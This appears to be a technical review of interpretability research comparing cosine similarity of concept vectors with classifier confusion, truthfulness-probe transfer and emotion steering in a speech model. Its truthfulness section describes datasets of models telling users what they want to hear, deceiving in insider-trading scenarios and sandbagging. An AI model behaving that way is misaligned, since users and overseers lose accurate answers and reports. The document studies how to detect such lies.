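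Human ratings support the interpretation more firmly. In Hollowell's data, the first component correlates at 0.72 with how pleasant or unpleasant people rate each emotion. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations that peaked at 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. The correlation depends on the layer, and in Gemma-4-E4B, with stories that Apertus-8B had written, it dropped from its peak to near zero within a few layers. The overall arrangement of the emotion vectors stayed similar, so tone may have stopped being their largest shared component at that depth.

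Shared tone could also affect steering. When Scherbakov and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B towards calm, with fear as the antagonist, and asked whether the future would be better than today, the reply opened with a claim to be "excited to share" a hopeful forecast, which is more cheerful than calm. This is only one illustrative output, and they did not measure how often steering towards one positive concept brings out another.

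### The separability test

Vectors as close as those for warmth and empathy could in principle be two noisy estimates of the same direction. Scherbakov and colleagues tested this for every concept in three models, as follows:

1. Split the stories for each concept into two halves, with 500 stories per pole in each, and compute a vector from each half.
2. Take the cosine between the two vectors as the concept's agreement with itself. Correct it upwards, because a vector from all 1,000 stories is less noisy than one from 500.
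3. Compute the cosine with the nearest other concept across halves, for example between warmth from the first half and empathy from the second. This prevents sampling noise that both concepts share within one half from making them look more alike.
4. Convert both cosines to sines and divide the sine for the neighbour by the sine for the concept itself.

The sine of the angle between two vectors of length 1 is the length of the part of one that is perpendicular to the other, so it measures how far apart their directions are. Warmth and empathy have a cosine of 0.943, which gives a sine of 0.333. If vectors from the two halves of the warmth stories have a cosine of 0.995, which is typical, the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard correction for doubling a sample, raises it to 2 × 0.995/(1 + 0.995) = 0.9975. The sine between estimates of warmth is then 0.071, so the sine between the two concepts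 is about 4.7 times as large. This ratio was above 2.4 for all 1,036 concepts in all three models.

So the neighbouring vectors are different directions, at least for stories of this kind. With eight stories per pole, the test would have failed to distinguish warmth from empathy, because the sine of the angle between two eight-story vectors for the same concept is typically about 0.9, almost three times the sine between the two concepts.

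Because the ratio depends on sample size, it can show only so much about confusion. Random error in a mean shrinks with the square root of the number of stories, so four times as many stories would roughly double every ratio. With enough stories, any two directions that are not exactly parallel would pass. But individual stories would scatter as widely as before, and the error formula from the constructed example depends on that scatter.

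Suppose the centres of two concepts are only 0.2 standard deviations apart. Even the best classifier gets 46 percent of texts wrong, barely better than a coin toss. But if a researcher averages 1,000 texts for each concept, the gap between the averages is 4.5 times its standard error, so the two centres are clearly different. The test on the concept vectors is stricter, because its noise term includes error in every direction, not just along the line between the centres. A classifier may well be accurate on concepts that pass the test, but the ratio doesn't give its error rate.

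The noise term also covers only one source of variation. Both halves contain stories from the same two generator models, and changing the generator moves the vectors much more than splitting the data does. In Qwen3-8B, a concept's vector from one generator's stories has a median cosine of 0.870 with its vector from the other's, lower than the cosine between warmth and empathy. Changing the generator may shift neighbouring vectors in the same way and leave the differences between them intact. Scherbakov and colleagues found such a common shift when they changed the prompt format, but they don't report the separability test across generators.

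Another reason the cosine is a poor guide to whether a classifier could sort warmth stories from empathy stories is that it leaves out the situations the stories describe. The mean activation on warmth stories is the midpoint between the warmth and coldness means, plus half the warmth vector. The midpoint reflects the situations that warmth and coldness stories share, and it cancels when one mean is subtracted from the other to get the warmth vector. In the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, the midpoint's distance from the average of all stories is about 0.95 times the length of the concept vector, almost twice the length of the half-vector that distinguishes warmth from coldness.

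Warmth stories and empathy stories may thus be much further apart than their vectors suggest. For example, if empathy stories more often involve someone in distress, a classifier could sort the stories accurately by detecting distress rather than any difference between warmth and empathy. High accuracy on raw stories would then be as misleading as a high cosine. A fair test would need warmth and empathy stories that start from the same premise.

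### Comparisons with antagonists only

Whenever Scherbakov and colleagues report an AUROC for a concept vector on held-out stories, the negatives are stories about that concept's antagonist. They do not test the vector on stories about neighbouring concepts, so they measure how well the warmth vector separates warmth from coldness, but not from empathy.

The contrast with the antagonist is also easy. Scherbakov and colleagues built a classifier that uses only the frequencies of words and word pairs, and its median AUROC on held-out English stories was 0.986. "Sorry" appears in 39 of 200 stories about admitting an error and in none of the matching stories about hiding one. The vectors encode more than such words. When the researchers replaced the 30 most distinctive words for each pole with neutral nouns and recomputed ten of the vectors, eight had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the original.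 But a vector's AUROC near 1 is unsurprising when word counts alone do almost as well, and it is weak evidence that the vector can separate neighbours, whose stories probably share much of their vocabulary.

Their test on real text comes closer to measuring false alarms. From 128,000 chat exchanges or web passages, they selected the 128 that scored highest for each pole of each concept and marked the words where the reading was strongest. A second language model then judged whether the marked words expressed the concept. It found at least one passage that clearly expressed the concept in 49 to 54 percent of the selected texts.

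About half of the strongest detections therefore had no clear example of the concept among the marked words. These could include texts about a neighbouring concept, texts where the marked words were generic, and cases where the judge was unsure. The paper doesn't report how many there were of each. Some concepts, such as specialised coding errors, are so rare in ordinary text that even a good detector would fill its top 128 with something else. The judge also rated only the named concept, so a text that the warmth vector found and the judge accepted might be an equally good example of empathy.

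The steering tests have the same limitation. The judge scored whether the output expressed the target concept, stayed on topic and read fluently, but not whether it expressed a related concept. Scherbakov and colleagues acknowledge that a strong reading may come from a nearby or correlated direction. As a first check, anyone could score their published warmth and empathy stories on both vectors and count how often the wrong vector gives the higher score.

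Hollowell's emotion vectors provide some evidence that close neighbours respond to the same text. Hollowell selected passages that activated the vectors strongly and compared how similarly each pair of vectors responded from token to token with how similar their directions were. The two similarities correlated at 0.907. Part of this agreement is mathematical, because if activations varied equally in every direction, the correlation between two vectors' readings would equal their cosine. Real activations vary unevenly, but the result shows that this does not change the relationship much, at least on text chosen for strong responses.

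A high cosine between two concept vectors is a reason to expect false alarms when each concept has its own detector and threshold. It doesn't show that a classifier choosing between the two concepts would confuse them, because that classifier uses the difference between their readings. For near-synonyms, a detector that responds to both concepts may not be wrong, since a text about someone who is scared is also about someone who is afraid.

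### Similarity measured by a classifier's errors

In *Rethinking Word Similarity*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025) define the similarity of two words as the degree to which a classifier confuses them. They draw on the psychologist Amos Tversky, who argued in 1977 that people compare things by whichever features suit the task, and that their similarity judgments depend on the direction of the comparison.

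The method, Word Confusion, uses BERT, a language model that produces a vector (an embedding) for each word in its sentence. The researcher picks a set of words, say red, green and blue, collects sentences that contain them, and trains a logistic regression to identify the word from its embedding. To compare burgundy with these colours, the researcher feeds the classifier an embedding of "burgundy". The probability it gives to "red" is the similarity of burgundy to red. In general, for a word wⱼ with embedding eⱼ,

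similarity(wᵢ, wⱼ) = p(wᵢ | eⱼ)

If wⱼ is itself one of the classes, the researcher ignores the probability of the correct answer and uses the rest.

Unlike cosine similarity, this measure depends on the order of the two concepts. The similarity of cat to animal is computed from the embedding of "cat" and the classifier's weights for "animal", while the similarity of animal to cat uses the embedding of "animal" and the weights for "cat". Zhou and colleagues found that the classifier gave "animal" a higher probability for cat embeddings than it gave "cat" for animal embeddings, an asymmetry that also appears in people's judgments.

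Confusions between emotions can be just as lopsided. In *TEMPER* (2026), crowd workers and a language model identified the emotion in short texts. The workers labelled 3 of 20 anger texts as disgust, and the language model did so 44 percent of the time. Both recognised disgust at least 94 percent of the time, and the workers never labelled a disgust text as anger. The human counts are small, but the language model's errors were lopsided in the same way.

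Word Confusion also depends on which other words are available as classes, whereas the cosine between two embeddings does not. Suppose the classifier labels burgundy as red with probability 0.8, green with 0.1 and blue with 0.1 (invented figures). If the researcher adds crimson as a class, the probability of red might drop to 0.4, although neither burgundy nor red has changed. Zhou and colleagues consider this dependence an advantage because a researcher can choose classes that suit the question. It also means that similarities from different sets of classes are not directly comparable.

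They compared both measures with human ratings on three standard collections of word pairs. The scores are Spearman correlations, which compare the order in which people and the measure rank the pairs:

| Collection | What people rated | Word Confusion | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEN | Relatedness, as in berry and seed | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| WordSim353 | Association, as in bank and money | 0.67 | 0.54 |
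| SimLex | Similarity of meaning, as in happy and glad | 0.44 | 0.39 |

For comparison, two people's ratings of all the MEN pairs correlated at 0.68, and on SimLex the ratings of two people correlated at 0.67 on average. Word Confusion thus comes close to the agreement between two people on relatedness, but both measures fall well short of it on similarity of meaning.

Zhou and colleagues used simple versions of cosine similarity and acknowledge that normalising the embeddings across the dataset could improve its performance. A trained classifier can learn to discount an offset that all the embeddings share, so some of its advantage over cosine similarity may come from a correction that centring would also provide.

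A second set of tests involved sorting words into two categories, such as positive and negative words, land and sea animals, or masculine and feminine nouns. Word Confusion had an average F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.86, while three versions of the cosine averaged 0.80 and the best of them reached 0.83. Cosines did slightly better at telling fashion terms from gaming terms and at French grammatical gender, and one version also did better on sentiment, scoring 0.84 against Word Confusion's 0.79.

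None of this tests whether a high cosine leads to confusion between concept directions, since the vectors represent individual words. Word Confusion could not answer that question alone either, because it defines similarity as confusion and so the two will always agree. The classifiers' accuracy is more informative. Zhou and colleagues trained classifiers to choose among 1,000 words using a single example of each, and the classifiers identified 90 percent of new examples correctly, compared with 0.1 percent by guessing.

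The error rate was 42 percent for words that occur more than 10 million times in BERT's training data and 3 percent for words that occur 100 to 1,000 times. It was 34 percent for words with more than ten dictionary senses and 4 percent for words with one. Zhou and colleagues suggest that common words are harder to identify because they have more meanings and their embeddings spread over a wider region. In the constructed example, a wider spread corresponds to a larger σ, which raises the error rate without changing the cosine between the centres.

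## Truthfulness probes: when the cosine predicts transfer and when it fails

The constructed example assumed the same noise in every direction. In a real model, a probe's weight on a direction where the activations barely vary has almost no effect on its scores, but that weight still affects the cosine. Two papers on truthfulness probes measured how much this matters by testing transfer, which means training a probe on one kind of true and false statement and computing its AUROC on another.

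Transfer is desirable in a general lie detector, but it would be confusion if the goal were one detector for false facts and another for false logic, because each would also react to examples meant for the other.

### Five types of truth and two types of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, published in February 2026, covers five types of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethical. The ethical set has 4,000 short items from an existing benchmark. Each of the other four sets has about 1,200 statements, half of them false. A language model wrote these statements, and the researchers filtered them by hand. The model made statements false in several ways, such as adding "not", changing a number or swapping a name, so that no single word would reveal which ones were false.

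The researchers also built two sets of lies. The first contains sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. The researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B multiple-choice science questions and recorded its answers as its beliefs. Then they asked again, adding a short biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. When the model switched to the user's answer, as it did 8.5 percent of the time, they labelled the reply a lie. Each lie has an honest counterpart, in which the same expert favours the answer the model already held.

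In the second set, which the researchers call expectation-inverted, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. A true statement then goes against the instruction, so they label it a lie. The label is debatable, but it separates what is true from what the user expects to hear. The rest of the collection consists of three existing deception tests: insider trading, role-play, and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

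The researchers averaged the layer 33 activations over the tokens of each reply and trained a logistic regression probe on each dataset. They chose this layer and probe type because the combination gave the best transfer among the five truth types, so the scores for those types may be slightly inflated.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples from its own dataset. The probes for the five types also transferred well to one another's datasets. For example, the definitional probe scored 0.99 on empirical statements. But the same five probes fell to about 0.55, close to chance, on sycophantic lies. The expectation-inverted probe scored about 0.28 on the five types.

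Reversing that probe's sign would turn 0.28 into 0.72, so its output carries a good deal of information about truth, but in the wrong direction. This is unsurprising, since the "lies" in its training data are true statements. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) likewise cautions that a below-chance score alone does not show that a model no longer represents truth.

A truth probe's ranking can reverse almost completely when it is tested on negated statements. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". At layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was close to 0, meaning the probes almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. They attribute this reversal to a direction that depends on whether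 the sentence contains a negation. Probes trained the same way on the middle layers transferred well, so a transfer score applies only to the layer where it was measured.

Transfer also depends on how developers trained the model. Post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant, appears to make the model represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods. Probes for four of the truth types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The similarity between probe directions changed similarly in two Qwen models, but only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily, so that result depends on how they fit the probes.

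### Two cosines and the same transfer scores

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) had already compared cosines with transfer in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They trained probes on seven question sets to predict whether a model's own answers were correct. Most probes transferred badly and had cosines below 0.5 with one another. The probes for two sets of general-knowledge questions had a cosine above 0.7 and transferred well. Across all pairs, the correlation between cosine and transfer was 0.59. The researchers concluded that different tasks have their own, nearly perpendicular truth directions.

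"Nearly perpendicular" understates the overlap in some of these pairs. The model has 3,584 dimensions, so a cosine just under 0.5 is about 30 standard deviations above the average for random directions. The correlation of 0.59 means that a linear fit on the cosines accounts for only 35 percent of the variation in transfer (R²).

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* attributes poor predictions of transfer to the use of the ordinary cosine. On its ten datasets, the ordinary cosine predicted transfer with an R² of 0.56, while the Mahalanobis cosine, which is weighted by the covariance of the data, had an R² of 0.98. The ordinary cosine was near 0 for most pairs of probes. It was nearly the same for the definitional and empirical probes, which transferred at 0.99, as for the sycophancy and definitional probes, which transferred at 0.60.

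Pairs with a higher ordinary cosine still tended to transfer better, but the size of the cosine was a poor predictor of how much better. When the researchers compared only the order of the pairs, the ordinary cosine accounted for 75 percent of the variation in rank, and the Mahalanobis cosine for 95 percent.

### The Mahalanobis cosine as a correlation

For two weight vectors u and v, the Mahalanobis cosine is

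cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) × √(vᵀΣv))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in a chosen dataset. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. If every coordinate had the same variance and no two varied together, Σ would cancel out, leaving the ordinary cosine. The name comes from the Mahalanobis distance between data points, which uses the inverse of Σ instead.

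This formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the dataset. A probe with weights u gives an activation x the score uᵀx. Over the dataset, the variance of that score is uᵀΣu, and the covariance between the scores of probes u and v is uᵀΣv. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the formula above. Two probes therefore have a Mahalanobis cosine of 1 if their scores are perfectly correlated on that dataset, whatever the angle between their weights.

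The two measures can even have opposite signs. Take w₁ = (1, 0.2) and w₂ = (1, −0.2). Their ordinary cosine is

(1 − 0.04) / 1.04 = 0.92

Suppose the two coordinates vary independently, with variance 0.01 for the first and 1 for the second. Each score then has variance 0.01 × 1 + 1 × 0.04 = 0.05, and the covariance of the scores is 0.01 × 1 − 1 × 0.04 = −0.03, so their correlation is −0.03/0.05, or −0.6. The correlation is negative because the weights on the second coordinate have opposite signs, and that coordinate accounts for most of the variation in the scores. The weights on the first coordinate are the same, but it hardly changes from text to text. For example, the activation (0.1, 1) scores 0.3 on w₁ and −0.1 on w₂, while (0.1, −1) scores −0.1 and 0.3.

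The truth probes mostly had the opposite problem, with low cosines between probes whose scores agreed. Suppose two weight vectors share a part of length 1 along a high-variance direction, and each also has an unrelated part of length 3 spread over thousands of low-variance dimensions. Their ordinary cosine is about 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. If the variance in those dimensions is a thousandth of the variance along the shared direction, the scores correlate at about 1/(1 + 0.009), or 0.99. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* attributes its near-zero cosines to this effect. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) raises the same concern about attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, and weights the heads' matrices by how the activations vary before comparing them.

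Correcting the problem requires the covariances between coordinates as well as their variances. When Ying and colleagues kept only the diagonal of Σ, which holds the variances, R² on the truth probes fell from 0.98 to 0.44, no better than the ordinary cosine in the same experiment.

The same two directions can have different Mahalanobis cosines on different datasets, because Σ is computed from the data. In the constructed example, a = (3, 1) and b = (3, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.8. At σ = 0.25, their scores correlate at 0.92 on an equal mix of A, B and neutral texts, because most of the variation comes from the coordinate that A and B share. On A and B texts alone, that coordinate varies only through noise, and the correlation is −0.31. The first mix resembles the A detector's task, in which it fired on nearly every B text, and the second resembles the task of choosing between A and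 B, which the classifier almost always did correctly.

For transfer, the papers use the covariance of the target dataset, on which the probe is tested. The Mahalanobis cosine can therefore differ between a definitional probe tested on sycophantic lies and a sycophancy probe tested on definitions, just as the AUROC can.

### Why transfer follows it in nearly a straight line

An R² of 0.98 is very high for a comparison between datasets as varied as fictional facts and insider trading. Ying and two colleagues, who wrote the February paper with a fourth researcher, explained the result in June 2026. Their proof assumes that true and false examples are equally common and that a probe's scores are Gaussian within each class.

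Let s be the probe's signal-to-noise ratio on the target data. As in the constructed example,

AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

The Mahalanobis cosine compares this probe with a reference probe trained on the target data itself. Suppose the reference probe separates the classes so cleanly that its score is practically a label, +1/2 for true and −1/2 for false. Its standard deviation is 1/2. Now rescale the first probe's scores so that the standard deviation within each class is 1 and the class means are s/2 and −s/2. The variance over both classes together is 1 + s²/4, and the covariance between score and label is s/2 × 1/2 = s/4. The correlation is therefore

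(s/4) / (1/2 × √(1 + s²/4)) = s/√(4 + s²)

If the reference probe separates the classes by z noise units instead of perfectly, the exact formula multiplies this result by √(1 + 4/z²). At z = 20, this changes the result by half a percent. The estimates of z are all above 20. They may be too high, but that matters less here because the researchers computed the covariance on the reference probe's training texts. The cosine therefore depends on how cleanly the probe separates those texts, even if it does worse on new ones.

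Plotted against s, both the AUROC and the Mahalanobis cosine are S-shaped: steep around 0 and flat at the ends. When one is plotted against the other, the flattening largely cancels. The slope at the centre is 1/√π, or about 0.564, which gives the straight line in the last column:

| s | AUROC | Mahalanobis cosine | 0.5 + 0.564 × cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
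| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.89 | 1.005 |

The slope of the true curve stays between 0.56 and 0.63 from s = 0 to s = 2, but falls to about 0.12 by s = 4 because the AUROC cannot exceed 1. Ying and colleagues found the same bend in their data. Most of the slopes they measured were slightly below 0.564, as expected when some pairs fall on the flat part of the curve.

The formulas also convert the transfer scores into Mahalanobis cosines. AUROCs of 0.99, 0.55 and 0.28 correspond to cosines of about 0.85, 0.09 and −0.38, respectively. The expectation-inverted probe therefore has a substantial negative correlation with a good truth probe.

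*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a stronger reversal that barely shows in the ordinary cosine. It trained probes for correctness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and tested them on HaluEval, a test of made-up content. The AUROC ranged from 0.18 to 0.47, yet the cosine between the two datasets' directions had an absolute value of only 0.08. If the scores are roughly Gaussian, an AUROC of 0.18 implies a Mahalanobis cosine of −0.54 or below. Judging by the ordinary cosine alone, one would expect the probe to be useless on HaluEval, but at its worst it would give systematically wrong answers.

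The proof also makes the R² of 0.98 less impressive as a prediction. When the reference probe is nearly perfect, the Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the first probe's scores and the true labels. That correlation is another measure of how well the first probe performs on the target data, so its agreement with the AUROC mostly follows from the definitions. The more informative result is how much worse the ordinary cosine predicts the AUROC.

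### Replication on other models and concepts

Ying and colleagues repeated the comparison on 24 datasets. They used the ten truthfulness sets from the first paper, six sets for classifying gender (from tweets and biographies, for example), and eight general language benchmarks, which include sentiment, news topics and common sense. They also tried other layers and two smaller models:

| Condition | R², Mahalanobis cosine | R², ordinary cosine |
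|---|---|---|
| Truth, Llama-3.3-70B, layer 33 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Truth, layers 20, 50 and 65 | 0.96 to 0.99 | 0.42 to 0.63 |
| Gender, layer 33 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| General benchmarks, layer 33 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Truth, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Truth, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.99 | 0.66 |

R² for the Mahalanobis cosine was at least 0.93 in every condition. For the ordinary cosine, it ranged from 0.72 on gender to 0.06 on the general benchmarks, where the ordinary cosine barely predicted transfer. The benchmarks are the closest of these tests to a comparison between different concepts, since a sentiment probe and a news-topic probe detect different things.

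The February paper reported 0.56 for the ordinary cosine on truth probes, but the June paper found 0.44 with the same model, layer and ten datasets. Neither paper explains the difference, though the most likely reason is that they split the data differently. The February paper used five-fold cross-validation, which trains each probe on 80 percent of a dataset, while the June paper trained on half and tested on the other half. Less training data makes the weights noisier, and noise in low-variance dimensions lowers the ordinary cosine without changing the scores much. That would also explain why the Mahalanobis figure stayed at 0.98.

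The extra noise would not affect every pair equally. The role-play set has only 371 texts, so the June paper trained that probe on about 185 of them, instead of the roughly 297 that an 80 percent split would have given. The sycophancy set has about 4,000, so its probe would lose less precision. This uneven noise shrinks some cosines more than others, which weakens the relationship between cosine and transfer.

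Simulations in the February paper show the same pattern. The researchers generated data with 500 to 1,000 dimensions, only a few of which varied much, and tried five distributions, some far from Gaussian. R² was 0.96 or higher for the Mahalanobis cosine in all five, but ranged from 0.01 to 0.55 for the ordinary cosine.

### Where the line breaks

Predicting transfer this way requires labelled examples from the target dataset to train the reference probe. A researcher who has those labels could instead run the first probe on the target data and measure its AUROC. The Mahalanobis cosine is therefore more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it. Ying and colleagues suggest finding the reference direction with a method that needs no labels, but they have not tested this.

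The linear relationship between the Mahalanobis cosine and the AUROC also depends on the type of probe. When Ying and colleagues replaced logistic regression with differences in means, R² fell from 0.98 to 0.79. A difference in means ignores noise, so its scores on the target data may match the labels poorly even if another direction separates the classes perfectly. The Mahalanobis cosine therefore predicts the AUROC less reliably for vectors like the 1,036 from matched stories.

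Class imbalance changes the slope. The variance between the classes contributes s²/4 to the total when the classes are equally common, and π(1 − π)s² when a share π of the examples is positive. At s = 2, the Mahalanobis cosine with a near-perfect reference falls from 0.71 when half the examples are positive to 0.27 when only 2 percent are, although the AUROC is 0.92 in both cases. A simulation that mixed datasets with between 0.4 and 50 percent positives gave an R² of 0.84. Lies are usually rare in real use, so a probe judged by its Mahalanobis cosine would look worse on everyday traffic than on a balanced test set.

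Weak signals also break the line, because they limit the AUROC that any linear probe can reach. If the best linear probe separates the target classes by only one noise unit, its AUROC is 0.76. A probe identical to it has a Mahalanobis cosine of 1, for which the usual line would predict near-perfect detection. Each dataset still follows its own line, but the slopes differ. In simulated data where the best possible separation ranged from 0.1 to 2 noise units, R² across all datasets was 0.67. The line may be less reliable for subtle concepts, since every dataset in the replication was easy enough for a probe to reach an AUROC above 0.95 on its own task.

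The covariance has to include the difference between the two classes as well as the scatter within them. With only the scatter within classes, the Mahalanobis cosine becomes s/z, which keeps rising in proportion to s while the AUROC levels off, and R² on the truth probes falls to 0.83.

### Similar probes and separate directions

A high cosine of either kind shows that two probes respond alike, but the model may still represent the two concepts separately. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* argues that a model may have truth directions specific to one domain even when probes transfer well or have similar directions.

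Suppose one coordinate separates true from false for both facts and logic, a second does so only for facts, and a third only for logic. If the shared coordinate carries the strongest signal, training might produce a probe with weights (3, 1, 0) for facts and one with weights (3, 0, 1) for logic, which have a cosine of 0.9. If the coordinates vary equally and independently, the two probes' scores also correlate at 0.9. But a probe that used only the second coordinate would detect false factual statements and miss false logical ones. Ordinary training doesn't find that probe, because ignoring the shared coordinate wouldn't reduce the training loss.

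To look for such directions, the researchers removed information from the activations. One method, LEACE, erases whatever a linear probe could use to tell true from false for a chosen truth type. New probes for the erased type fell to chance, as intended. New probes for the other types still worked almost perfectly on their own data, so those types did not depend only on the erased information. Some of these probes still transferred to certain types but now failed on others, which suggests that some directions are shared by several types but not all.

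A second method works from general to specific. The researchers trained a probe on all domains together, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process with a new probe. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85 percent on logical statements to 100 percent on insider-trading examples. After removing the directions that several domains shared, the researchers trained probes on single domains. These probes were still accurate on their own domains but close to chance on the others.

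Some of the domain-specific directions may reflect the datasets more than truth. A language model wrote most of the statements, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have left subtle patterns in them. A probe that learned a pattern in how the model falsified fictional facts would work on fiction and fail elsewhere, just as a probe that found a truth direction specific to fiction would.

The steering results give some evidence against the idea that domain-specific directions only capture quirks of their datasets. On 1,024 factual questions, these directions raised the ratio of the correct answer's probability to a wrong answer's by about 5 percent on average in Llama-3.1-8B, while the general direction lowered it by about 7 percent. A direction that only captured dataset quirks would be unlikely to help. However, the effects are small, and the questions all test factual knowledge, which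 favours directions from factual datasets. The sycophancy-specific direction lowered the ratio more than the general one did.

A probe trained on all the datasets together scored about as well on each as the best single-dataset probe, so one direction can work for all of them. But the model may not represent truth in general along that direction. If two domains had perpendicular truth directions of equal length, their sum would have a cosine of 0.71 with each and could detect falsehoods in both. The researchers suggest that such a combination may be why the general direction detects falsehoods but doesn't make the model more truthful.

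Azizian and colleagues found that adding the weights of their seven separate probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven tasks. They take this as further evidence that the directions are perpendicular, arguing that overlapping probes would interfere with one another. But probes with positive cosine similarity would reinforce their common part when added, so the result fits a shared truth direction equally well.

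## Emotions in a speech model: told apart by a probe, mixed up by steering

A linear probe can distinguish anger from surprise in the activations of Moshi, an open speech model, but steering Moshi towards either emotion makes its voice sound more happy than angry or surprised. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026) reports both results and the cosines between the emotion directions. The study is a single-author preprint from October that covers only one model, and a classifier rather than human listeners judged the speech.

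### From acted recordings to steered speech

Moshi is a full-duplex model, meaning it listens and speaks at the same time. It has 32 layers with 4,096-dimensional activations. As it speaks, it produces an "inner monologue" in text and 12.5 sets of audio codes per second. A codec, which can also compress sound into codes, turns these codes into speech.

The emotion directions come from ESD, a collection in which ten English speakers read sentences in angry, happy, sad, surprised and neutral voices. Kuli replaced Moshi's own audio codes with those of a recording and forced the transcript through the inner monologue, so that Moshi was in effect speaking the recording. The residual stream over the last few frames gave one activation per clip. Each emotion's direction is the mean activation of 800 of its clips minus the mean activation of neutral clips.

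Kuli steered Moshi by adding the direction to the output of layers 0, 8 and 24 at every frame. The added vector was 30 percent of a typical activation's length at layer 0, 22 percent at layer 8 and 7 percent at layer 24. In the main test, Moshi read 720 emotionally neutral sentences with the words forced, so only the delivery could change. In another test, it replied to an emotional recording in its own words.

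A separate classifier, emotion2vec+, assigned each clip a probability for every emotion label. Because it classifies silence as sadness, Kuli scored only clips with at least 1.5 seconds of voice.

### Self-agreement as the yardstick

At layer 24, the angry and happy directions have a cosine of 0.69 when both are computed from all ten speakers. To find out how high a cosine to expect, Kuli split the speakers into two groups of five, computed every direction from each group, and compared the directions across groups. The angry direction from one group has a cosine of 0.65 with the other group's angry direction and 0.60 with its surprise direction. For the happy direction, the cosines are 0.60 with the other group's happy direction and 0.59 with its surprise direction.

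The cosine of 0.60 between anger and surprise should be compared with the self-agreement figure of 0.65, which is the cosine between directions for the same emotion in different voices. By that standard, anger resembles surprise almost as much as it resembles anger in other voices, though 0.60 would look like moderate overlap if compared with 1. Self-agreement was much higher in the split-half tests on text concepts, where both halves came from the same generators.

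Correcting the cosine for imperfect self-agreement makes the overlap clearer. For each of the three high-arousal emotions (anger, happiness and surprise), self-agreement exceeds the cosine with the nearest other emotion by 0.01 to 0.05. This puts surprise's self-agreement at about 0.61 to 0.65, so the corrected cosine between anger and surprise is 0.92 to 0.95. For sadness, the gap is much larger, at 0.58.

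Vectors for the same emotion can also agree only modestly outside speech. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed emotion vectors from stories by three generator models. Vectors for the same emotion had an average cosine of only 0.60 to 0.71 across generators.

Cosines between different emotions fell by about a third when the directions no longer shared speakers, so Kuli attributes that third of the apparent similarity to speaker identity. That term is a little loose, because the same speakers also recorded the neutral clips, and subtracting those cancels whatever is constant in a voice. The directions still reflect how these particular people depart from their neutral voices, plus any quirks of the neutral recordings, which enter every direction. Either could make two emotions look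 more alike than they would in new voices, so the cosine of 0.69 overstates the overlap between anger and happiness.

Speaker and emotion can also be hard to separate when steering. In *A Geometric Perspective on Composable Emotion Steering in Text-to-Speech Models*, Wang, Bailey and Dang (2026) trained emotion probes on two modules of CosyVoice2. The best accuracy in the language model that plans the speech was 80 percent on familiar speakers and 71 percent on new ones, compared with 89 and 62 percent in the module that renders the sound. Strong steering in the rendering module lowered the output's similarity to the intended speaker's voice from 0.871 to 0.807, while steering in the language model left it at 0.870. This difference is probably due in large part to the rendering module taking the speaker's voice as a direct input.

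### Probe accuracy and steered speech

Kuli trained the probes on the same kind of activations used to compute the directions, with 60 clips per emotion, and tested them on speakers outside the training data. At layer 24, the probes separated angry from happy with 75 percent accuracy, happy from surprise with 74 percent, and angry from surprise with 87.5 percent. Accuracy in classifying all three emotions was 68 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing. The samples are small, so each figure could be off by several points.

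Anger and surprise have the highest reported cosine across speaker groups, yet they are the easiest of the three pairs to tell apart. As in the constructed example, a probe can separate two emotions using only the features that differ between them. Each steering direction contrasts an emotion only with neutral speech, so it also contains what the two emotions share.

The classifier's average scores for the forced sentences were as follows:

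| Steered towards | Angry | Happy | Sad | Surprise | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.001 | 0.163 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.635 |
| Angry | 0.177 | 0.328 | 0.032 | 0.084 | 0.042 |
| Happy | 0.007 | 0.481 | 0.057 | 0.276 | 0.018 |
| Sad | 0.008 | 0.037 | 0.650 | 0.015 | 0.134 |
| Surprise | 0.002 | 0.463 | 0.186 | 0.136 | 0.013 |

Only happiness and sadness score highest when requested, and only with sadness does no other emotion score nearly as high. Real recordings scored 0.717 for anger, 0.633 for happiness, 0.448 for sadness and 0.458 for surprise. Steered sadness seems to score higher than real sadness, but Kuli did not filter the real recordings for silence. In another set, the sad recordings that passed the filter averaged 0.720, so the steered voice is probably a little less sad than real sad speech.

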